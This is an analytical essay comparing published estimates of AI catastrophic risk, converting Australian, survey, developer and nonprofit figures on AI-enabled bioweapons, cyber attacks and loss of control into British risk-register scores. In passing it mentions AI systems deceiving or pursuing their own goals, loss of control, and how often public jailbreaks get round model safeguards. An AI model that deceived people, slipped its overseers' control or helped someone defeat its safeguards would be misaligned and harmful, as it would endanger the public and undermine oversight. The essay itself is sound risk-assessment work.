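British officials score malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, so the two misuse figures need converting. Let p be the five-year probability. If the yearly chance of an event is constant, the probability over two years is

1 − (1 − p)^(2/5).

For access to dangerous capabilities, the working is:

| Step | If p is 40% | If p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
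| Chance of no event in five years | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Chance of no event in one year (fifth root) | 0.903 | 0.871 |
| Chance of no event in two years (squared) | 0.815 | 0.758 |
| Chance of at least one event in two years | 18.5% | 24.2% |

The likelihood score is therefore 4, for chances of 5–25%, rather than 5. It narrowly misses a 5, since any five-year figure above about 51% would convert to more than 25%. Open-weight misuse converts to 27–43% and still scores 5. Unauthorised agent actions would presumably count as non-malicious, so their 40–50% would need no conversion and would also score 5. Two threats with the same median would then get different scores only because Britain assesses them over different periods.

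Assuming a constant yearly chance is convenient but probably wrong for AI. If the rate of harmful events instead doubles every year while the five-year probability stays at 40–50%, the chance of an event in the first two years is only 4.8–6.5%, on the border between scores of 3 and 4. In the last two years it is 33–42%, which scores 5. The same five-year forecast can therefore support a score of 3, 4 or 5, depending on how fast the danger grows and when officials assess it.

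### Any serious harm, or one worst case

More importantly, a British likelihood refers to one scenario. Guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry required this scenario to be "challenging yet plausible" and to rest on material such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. "Moderate or greater harm" instead covers every event above a low threshold, from a single expensive cyber attack to a biological attack that kills thousands. The experts also had to decide for themselves how much AI must contribute before an event counts.

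The Strategist article puts the panel's two answers side by side, saying that the event is 40–50% likely and that, if it happens, it causes 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion of damage. The 40–50% is the likelihood of an event that passes nine deaths or A$20 million of damage, and most events that pass that threshold may not reach the higher range. The two answers therefore don't establish a 40–50% chance of at least 201 deaths, though a reader could easily conclude that they do.

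To see how much this matters, take the middle of the range, 45%, and let q be the share of moderate-or-greater events that also reach the "severe" level. If events are independent and their rate is constant, the two-year chance of at least one severe event is

1 − 0.55^(0.4q).

| Share of events that reach "severe" | Chance over two years | British likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21% | 4 |
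| 50% | 11% | 4 |
| 10% | 2.4% | 3 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 2 |

The score stays at 4 only if more than about a fifth of the events are severe. The panel's severity ratings suggest that many members expected a large share to be severe, since the median expert expected severe harm if the threat occurred. But they may have pictured a bioweapon when rating severity and a costly hack when rating likelihood. The survey results can't rule this out because each expert gave only one likelihood per threat.

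Good Ancestors also described the harm as annual, whereas British officials score the harm from one scenario. If 20 attacks in a year each killed 20 people, the 400 deaths would be "severe" on the Australian scale, but each attack would score only 2 for impact in Britain.

A threshold has one advantage over a scenario, which is that it covers attacks nobody thought to write down. A minister who wants to know the total danger from a technology would find the probabilities of passing nine deaths, 41, 201 and so on more useful than a British score.

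### The comparisons with British risks

An article in The Strategist rates loss of control of AI as comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, and other AI threats as similar to attacks on critical infrastructure or large-scale CBRN attacks. It rates all five AI threats above "traditional" risks such as terrorist attacks on public transport. The article used the British figures available in 2025, and its comparisons can be roughly checked against the 2026 edition of the register.

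The comparison with infrastructure attacks is fairly accurate. Britain gives cyber attacks on infrastructure a 5–25% chance over two years, and the converted Australian figure for dangerous capabilities, 18–24%, falls within that range. The comparison with CBRN attacks is inaccurate, because Britain gives a catastrophic CBRN attack a chance of under 1% and the Australian figure is at least 18 times as high. The Australian panel was not necessarily more alarmed than British officials, since the threat it assessed includes hacking and has a far lower threshold for harm.

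The claim about traditional risks depends on which risk is used for comparison. The 2026 register gives terrorist attacks in publicly accessible places a likelihood above 25% over two years and a "significant" impact, which covers the same death toll as "severe" in the Stress Test. Access to dangerous capabilities has the same impact but a lower likelihood score, so it doesn't exceed the terrorism risk.

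The estimated chance of loss of control over AI, 10–20% over five years, falls within the register's 5–25% range for a pandemic over the same period. However, the UK Health Security Agency put the chance of a pandemic from influenza or a new coronavirus above 25% over five years, as reported by Le Net (2026) in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. The consequences match even less closely. If half the population fell ill, as in the register's pandemic scenario, and one in 1,000 of those people died, the toll would be about 35,000. An AI incident that killed 1,001 people would get the same impact score.

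### The Queensland and MIT survey

A larger survey covered much greater harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks for the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

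For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" future with no additional AI-specific safeguards, and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments. Asking for a whole distribution avoids the main weakness of the Stress Test, because each probability refers to a stated level of harm.

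The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale social damage, such as global democratic collapse.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |

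These are the panel's average answers. The intervals show how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts. They don't measure how far the whole group might be from the truth. Assuming a constant rate, 21% converts to about 9% over two years, which scores 4 on the UK scale. The 12% estimate with mitigations converts to almost exactly 5%, the boundary between scores of 3 and 4.

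The survey's definition of "catastrophe" also covers more than events that kill a million people. Its thresholds for deaths and money imply US$100,000 per death, whereas Swiss officials count a death as CHF 7.4 million of damage. Financial losses alone could therefore make an event catastrophic even if it killed far fewer than a million people. The researchers raised the financial threshold from US$10 billion after a pilot because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. An expert who gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophe might have meant 20% for financially ruinous cyberattacks and 1% for a weapon that kills a million people, but the published average doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

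| | Stress Test, dangerous capabilities | Delphi survey, weapons and cyberattacks | British register, catastrophic CBRN attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | any harm above nine deaths or A$20 million | over a million deaths, US$100 billion or similar social harm | one specified attack |
| Place | Australia | worldwide | mainly the UK |
| Period | five years | five years | two years |
| Figure | 40–50% (median) | 21% (mean) | under 1% |

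### Overlapping categories

The two highest-rated misuse categories in the Delphi survey overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, so it matches AI-enabled misuse more closely. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the cause is misuse, an accident or a system pursuing goals of its own. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a model that helped someone make a bioweapon could plausibly belong to both. The chance of a catastrophe in at least one category would be about 21% if the two were identical, and 42.5% if they did not overlap and a catastrophe in one ruled out a catastrophe in the other.

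The same problem affects the survey's best-known finding, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. The researchers warn against this reading because catastrophes are likely to be correlated and the survey did not ask for a combined probability. Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, put the overall chance at "at least" 10% in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). This is a cautious summary, since the overall chance can't be lower than the largest single estimate, 21.5%.

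In the Stress Test, a terrorist who removed the safeguards from an open-weight model and used it to build a weapon would count under both misuse threats, so adding the two threats' likelihoods would count that attack twice.

### Objections to surveying AI experts

Experts who study AI risk may overestimate it, and those who answer surveys about it may do so even more. The Delphi researchers could track invitations for only some recruitment channels. They invited 826 people through those channels, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form.

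Even modest self-selection can shift a survey average a lot. Suppose 30% of all AI experts are worried and would give a catastrophe a 40% chance, while the other 70% would give it 5%. The average across all experts is 15.5%. If the worried experts are three times as likely to take part, then even with honest answers the survey average rises to about 25%.

Saeri and colleagues concede most of this. They accept that people who nominate themselves may be unusually concerned, that experts may be especially worried about their own specialities, and that in earlier research subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records. They chose specialists anyway because general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a good reason to trust the survey's ranking more than its percentages.

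They also reply that the panel's judgements agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This offers little reassurance to anyone who needs a specific number, because an estimate of about 2% would also be within an order of magnitude of 21%. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures (0.01–0.35% by 2030), but one of the tournaments the researchers cite defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths rather than one million. Biosecurity specialists have forecast narrower events, which are easier to compare.

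The choice between mean and median also affects the results. If eight out of ten experts gave a risk a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other two gave it 85%, the mean would be 21% and the median 5%. The Delphi panel disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, so a few very worried members may have raised its means a lot. The Stress Test used medians, which avoid this problem but don't show how many people hold extreme views.

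The surveys are also not independent of each other. Alexander Saeri, who led the Delphi study, contributed to the Stress Test, and Greg Sadler, the Stress Test's lead author, co-wrote the Delphi paper. Many of the Delphi paper's co-authors took part as experts. The researchers point out that they collected answers anonymously and reported only totals and averages. Anonymity limits the influence of any one person's interests, but it can't correct a view that most of the panel shares.

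Both surveys also lack the classified intelligence that British assessors use. It would help most with estimating how many groups want to carry out an attack, which academics and lawyers have little means of doing. Intelligence could raise or lower the estimates, since agencies may know of plots that the public doesn't or may know that few capable groups are interested. Good Ancestors made its method, definitions and scenarios available to Australian security agencies so that they could repeat the exercise with their own information. This would take little effort, and comparing the two sets of answers would be useful even if the agencies kept the results secret.

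### How the Australian government has responded

Australia has not publicly adopted the Stress Test's scores, and it doesn't appear to have published any of its own. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the mandatory rules for high-risk AI that the government had proposed, according to Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'*. The plan left "the most serious risks" to existing bodies, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* commits the Department of Home Affairs, the intelligence agencies and the police to continuing their efforts to reduce them.

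The government has since created some of what Good Ancestors asked for. It has set up an Australian AI Safety Institute, with a budget of A$29.4 million over four years and a remit that includes the risks of frontier models. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, compares this budget with around A$460 million for Britain's AI Security Institute in the 2025 spending review. By July 2026 the prime minister's department also had an Office of AI, and the law firm Lander & Rogers reported that a proposed legal framework was due in early 2027. The government's priorities for AI consumer safety, published that month, include a "digital duty of care" for technology companies. Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, noted that the government had first promised this duty in 2024, and asked whether a pattern of "drift, fragmentation and delay" would persist.

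The proposal closest to the Stress Test's subject concerns critical infrastructure. In 2026 the government consulted on amendments that would let a minister restrict risky suppliers across a whole sector, such as energy or water. The minister would first have to find a "material risk" to national security. Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) supports the change but argues that the minister would lack the information to make that finding unless AI developers disclosed test results and reported incidents.

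## Estimates by AI developers and nonprofits

AI developers already publish some of the test results that Good Ancestors thought an Australian minister would need. To turn a model's test results into a score for an event, like those in the British register, someone has to estimate how many people would misuse the model and how often they would succeed. Nonprofit researchers have made such estimates with the help of experts. In August 2026, Anthropic included some rough probabilities of its own in a risk report.

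### Thresholds and test scores

Developers mostly manage catastrophic risk with capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do. If tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that nobody measures risk in this process, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels, "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels". Both companies define these levels by what a model could help someone do, not by how likely anyone is to do it.

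Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for novel ones, CB-2. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model and its test results, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it does not cross CB-2. An official scoring a biological attack could infer that the model might raise attackers' capability, but the classification contains no information about their intent.

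Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the trial that comes closest to measuring uplift. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Claude, and the test group had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

| Help available | Average mark | Ratio to control group |
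|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards was a ratio of 2.8. Opus 4 fell below it, but if the 13-point margin is accurate, the true score could be from 50% to 76% and the ratio from 2.0 to 3.0. The trial therefore couldn't establish whether the model was above or below the threshold, but Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

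Multiplying the chance of an attack by 2.53 would be a mistake, because a plan with a mark of 63% does not have a 63% chance of working. All the participants who used Opus 4 made critical errors, so the chance of success could have been close to zero in both groups. The result is also old. Anthropic did not repeat the trial on Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February, because it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models whose need for strict safeguards is in doubt.

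For its most capable models, Anthropic relies heavily on expert opinion. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the decision that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It found that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. This is weak evidence that the model falls below the threshold. If a quarter of all qualified experts would find a model alarming, a randomly chosen panel of three would include none of them 42% of the time.

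The thresholds in Anthropic's main safety policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, according to the company's list of its voluntary commitments. They do not cover hacking, and the company handles cyber risk under a separate compliance framework. Its risk reports give no overall rating for cyber misuse to compare with the three cyber attacks that Britain added to its register in 2026.

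### Ratings in words

Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February report gives its overall ratings in words. It rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Neither rating includes a percentage range or a time period, so neither can be converted to a British score.

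Anthropic also uses "absolute" risk in an unusual sense, to mean the risk that the whole industry would create if every developer had similar models and practices. Its "marginal" risk is what its own models add to the risk from other developers' models. The marginal risk can be tiny even if AI as a whole has made attacks much more likely, because an attacker whom Claude refuses may get the same help elsewhere. Both terms mean something different in a national risk assessment, where an absolute probability covers every cause.

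Anthropic supports its rating for known weapons with a safety argument, a series of claims meant to show that the risk is acceptable. It expects that a non-expert would need the model's help for weeks or months. Getting that help would require a reliable way around the safeguards, and Anthropic believes such methods are rare. In the argument's one estimate of frequency, made in 2025, the company expected effective, publicly known methods to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February it had not learned of any in more than six months. This is useful evidence about the safeguards, but calculating the probability of harm would also require an estimate of how many people are trying.

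An argument like this can fail because of something its writers don't know. The August report revealed that Anthropic had run contractors' conversations without its biological filters for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company had introduced its upgraded filters only in May 2025, so the lapse must have included February 2026, when it rated the risk very low. About 50,000 people had access, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Probably few if any of them wanted a weapon, but it is more worrying that there may be other lapses nobody has found.

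Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low", apparently in the chapter on weapons. Because the ratings are not percentages, readers can't tell whether this was a small correction or a tenfold one. A similar change got more press attention, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) makes clear that it concerned misalignment, not misuse.

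Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, including risks from CBRN weapons and cyber attacks. They may give the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or numbers. It can take the form of a word such as "moderate", with no percentages, or of a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

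### A developer's probability

In August, Anthropic gave percentage estimates for a catastrophe worse than Covid-19 caused by a novel biological or chemical weapon. Mowshowitz reports the estimates, which divide the event into three steps.

| Step | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| A given well-resourced group tries to develop such a weapon | 1–10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1–10% |
| Someone releases the weapon within a decade, on purpose or by accident | 5–20% |

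Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall range is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times the figures for a single group, as they would be if the world had about ten such groups.

The high end, 2% per decade, is about 0.4% over two years and would score 2 for likelihood in Britain. The low end is about 0.001% and would score 1. Both fit the register's figure of under 1% for a catastrophic CBRN attack, but this is a weak test because almost any small number would fit. The range seems to cover the total risk of the event, so it doesn't show how much comes from AI.

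Anthropic calls this risk low, which describes its probability better than its expected loss. The company expects damage at least ten times that of Covid-19, and its February report cites an estimate that Covid had cost $13.8 trillion in lost economic output by 2024. For a loss ten times that size, the expected loss is about $276 billion a year at a probability of 0.2% a year and about $700 million a year at the low end of the range, a difference large enough to change how a government would respond.

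Mowshowitz thinks the estimates are too low, particularly for attempts by large states and for accidental releases, and distrusts arguments that multiply the probabilities of several unlikely steps. The result is sensitive to its inputs. If all three high-end figures are doubled and there are ten groups, the chance rises from 2% to about 15% per decade, or 3.2% over two years, which would score 3. DHS faced the same problem with its event trees, which had many more steps.

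### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting. They asked the panel directly for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofit that ran the study, drew the specialists from leading university laboratories, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Because almost a third of its members were generalists, the panel was more varied than the groups in the Australian surveys.

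Participants gave a baseline forecast first. They then gave forecasts for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some stated level of ability, in most cases several years earlier than they expected. Further scenarios added safeguards. These are the specialists' median answers:

| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
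| AI gives half of non-experts a specified laboratory skill | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The 0.4% figure is for the same scenario as the 1.25% figure, not the better-known 1.5%. In that scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline of 0.3%, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of those points, or about 89%. The generalists answered the capability questions similarly to the specialists, which is some evidence that the specialists were not simply alarmed about their own field.

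Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The 1.5% estimate was conditional on AI matching the virologists, so its condition had been met before the study came out.

The participants' original answers don't show whether they would put the risk at 1.5% a year now that AI has passed the test. Someone who gives 0.3% overall, and 1.5% if AI passes, can't consistently put the chance of a pass above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. That person should move to 1.5% on learning that AI has passed. But an early pass is also evidence about the test, which may have been easier than it looked, or a weaker guide to what a model can do for someone in a laboratory. By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting that all its models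 beat the average expert on the same test, and it published the scores only to show a trend. If the participants had known how soon AI would pass, they might have chosen a figure between 0.3% and 1.5%.

A second model gives a similar result for a narrower event, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines historical cases with expert estimates. It estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave more science graduates certain abilities. The paper equates this rise to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing the deaths by the rise in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Anthropic's February report cited this work as preliminary evidence that AI could materially increase the risk, but did not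 repeat the percentages in its discussion.

### The estimates on the British scale

If the yearly chance stays constant, the estimates convert as follows:

| Estimate | Per year | Over two years | British likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, baseline | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2 |
| The same, if AI matches the virologists | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3 |
| The same, if AI gives non-experts the laboratory skill | 1.25% | 2.5% | 3 |
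| The same, with that skill and both safeguards | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2 |
| Lone attacker, baseline | 0.15% | 0.3% | 2 |
| Lone attacker, with help from AI | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3 |

AI moves the score from 2 to 3 in each case, and the safeguards bring it back to 2. The British bands are narrow enough that a fivefold rise like the one from 0.3% to 1.5% was certain to change the score.

These scores are only indicative, mainly because the study counted deaths anywhere in the world. Britain has a little under 1% of the world's population, so if 100,000 deaths were spread evenly, about 840 would be British. On deaths alone, that would score 4 for impact rather than 5. Epidemics spread unevenly, though, and some might barely reach Britain. If only a third of epidemics did serious harm there, the 3.0% likelihood would fall to 1.0%, on the border between scores of 2 and 3.

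The difference in death thresholds has the opposite effect. The top British impact score starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so an attack that killed 5,000 people in Britain would receive that score but would not count in the study. Smaller attacks are probably more likely than larger ones, and including them would have raised the study's figures.

"Human-caused" is also broader than "attack", since in ordinary usage it would include a laboratory accident, which British officials would score over five years and under a different entry. The 3.0% is a conditional probability that assumes a particular advance in AI, whereas a score in the register is supposed to reflect the world as it is, including the AI attackers actually have. The baseline of 0.6% agrees with the register's figure of under 1% for a catastrophic CBRN attack, but given these differences the agreement may be a coincidence.

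### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

SaferAI, another nonprofit, starts from benchmark results and works towards money lost. Murray and colleagues built nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each one calculates an expected yearly loss,

R = N × f × P × D,

where N is the number of attackers, f is how often each one tries in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the damage from a success.

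To estimate P, the researchers split an attack into stages taken from a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They assume the attacker must get through every stage, so P is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the one before. They first set the model's values for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using reports from police, security companies and government agencies, and an expert then checks them.

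The researchers next chose two benchmarks of 40 hacking tasks each, Cybench and BountyBench, and ranked the tasks by difficulty. They then asked experts to estimate N, f, D and the chance at each stage if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given level. These estimates link benchmark scores to losses, so the model can produce a new figure whenever a better AI is tested. Neither benchmark measures how well an AI deceives people, so the phishing model has to extrapolate from tests of other skills.

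The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, for which each expert had to give about 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for every estimate. For all nine scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

The computer then combines the estimates by simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Drawing every value from the same expert matters because some experts are pessimistic about every factor. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes none. The first expects losses to rise 16-fold and the second expects no rise, so the average multiplier is 8.5. Mixing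 their answers factor by factor would lower the average to 1.5⁴, or about 5.1.

By the models' estimates, the best AI of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the human experts' estimates were so skewed that more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were better than the mean, which a small number of very bad outcomes pulled up. A made-up case with the same shape is an 80% chance that losses rise 1.5-fold and a 20% chance that they rise 20-fold. The mean is a 5.2-fold rise, which describes neither outcome well. Murray and colleagues plot the middle half of the estimates beside each mean, and quoting the mean alone omits that range, which is the most important information in the chart.

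In the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts thought current tools might get in a skilled attacker's way. But part of the fall seems to come from how the experts described their uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the model calculates the mean as

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. Take a baseline with a = 10, m = 20 and b = 160, which has a mean of 42. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely value to 25 but gives a narrower range, from 15 to 45, the mean falls to 27. The expert believes that AI makes things worse, and the model reports an improvement of more than a third.

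Human and simulated experts also disagreed about ransomware attacks on small firms, the one scenario they both assessed. Their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the overall increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts' estimates were similarly low for the other eight models, those models understate the effect of AI.

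Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and present them as a starting point for criticism. The numbers are also out of date, because AI has become much better at hacking since the team made them, when the best available scores were about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Their second setting, in which AI can do every task in both benchmarks, may now be more relevant, and it has higher expected losses.

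### How the estimates compare

| Estimate | Event | Period | People affected | Role of AI | Evidence | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | catastrophe from a known chemical or biological weapon | none given | no country specified | contribution of AI models | model tests and a safety argument | "very low but not negligible" |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | catastrophe from a novel weapon | ten years | worldwide | seems to cover all causes | judgements on three steps | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 |
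| Forecasting Research Institute | human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | worldwide | conditional on AI's abilities | 46 specialists and 22 forecasters | 0.3%, rising to 1.5% |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities* | epidemic caused by a lone attacker | one year | no country specified | conditional on AI's abilities | past cases and expert estimates | 0.15%, rising to 1.0% |
| SaferAI | nine kinds of cyber attack | one year | particular types of victim | conditional on benchmark results | incident data, human and simulated experts | expected loss in dollars |
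| British register | one specified catastrophic CBRN attack | two years | mainly the UK | one influence among many | intelligence and expert review | under 1% |
| NCSC | AI increases the volume and impact of intrusions | to 2027 | mainly the UK | cause of the increase | intelligence and open sources | "highly likely" (80–90%) |
| US Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, 2006 | attacks with 28 biological agents | not public | United States | none | event tree and expert estimates | classified, with relative risks |

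The two epidemic models are the closest match. A lone attacker's epidemic is one kind of human-caused epidemic, so the 0.15% estimate is consistent with the 0.3% estimate. Every other pair covers different events, different periods, or both. The largest percentage in the table, 80–90%, is for a trend that could be mild, and the smallest are for events that could kill millions.

Unlike the government figures, the nonprofits' figures include a value with AI and a value without it. A pair like 0.3% and 1.5% would be a natural way for British risk owners to report AI's effect, and the risk owners could draw on intelligence that the nonprofits lack.

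### Whether to publish the numbers

Murray and colleagues argue that experts who see detailed numbers can find exactly where they disagree. Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's August report illustrates this. The company gave only a rating for misalignment, so a critic could only propose "medium" instead of "low", and Mowshowitz conceded that nobody has a strict definition of either. On novel weapons, Mowshowitz could point to the step that looked wrong and explain why.

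Outsiders can also scrutinise ratings expressed in words, but they need more access. This scrutiny matters because a developer has an obvious interest in a low rating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and expected the company to change the public version afterwards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes rules for such reviews. The trust that oversees the company could have asked for one in August but had not, according to Mowshowitz.

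Governments can also use numerical estimates to choose between defences. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 calls understanding the severity and likelihood of AI risks "essential for effective risk management and governance", as quoted by ASIS International (2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the two safeguards cut the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. If each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, that saves at least 850 expected lives a year worldwide. At the Swiss value of CHF 7.4 million per death, the benefit is about CHF 6.3 billion a year.

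The objection is that 850 looks like a measurement, but it comes from medians of guesses about a scenario that did not exist, with far too few past cases to check them against. Human and simulated experts differed by more than a factor of ten on a type of crime that happens every day, so there is no reason to expect better estimates for engineered epidemics. People will also quote published figures without their conditions. Many readers will see the 1.5% described as "the risk of an AI pandemic", although it covers all human-caused epidemics and depends on an assumption about AI.

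How much this matters depends on the cost of the safeguards. If the estimate of CHF 6.3 billion were ten times too high, spending CHF 100 million a year would still be worthwhile, but spending CHF 3 billion would not. Readers need a published range, rather than a single median or the word "low", to see whether an error could change the decision.

Secrecy is a better reason for leaving things out. Anthropic removes some details from its public reports for safety, and a probability for each technical stage of a biological attack could show an attacker where to concentrate. An overall probability reveals much less, but critics can't do much with a total alone. Anthropic's three steps ("someone tries", "the attempt succeeds" and "someone releases the weapon") are a reasonable compromise, because they gave Mowshowitz enough detail to argue with and wouldn't teach a terrorist anything.
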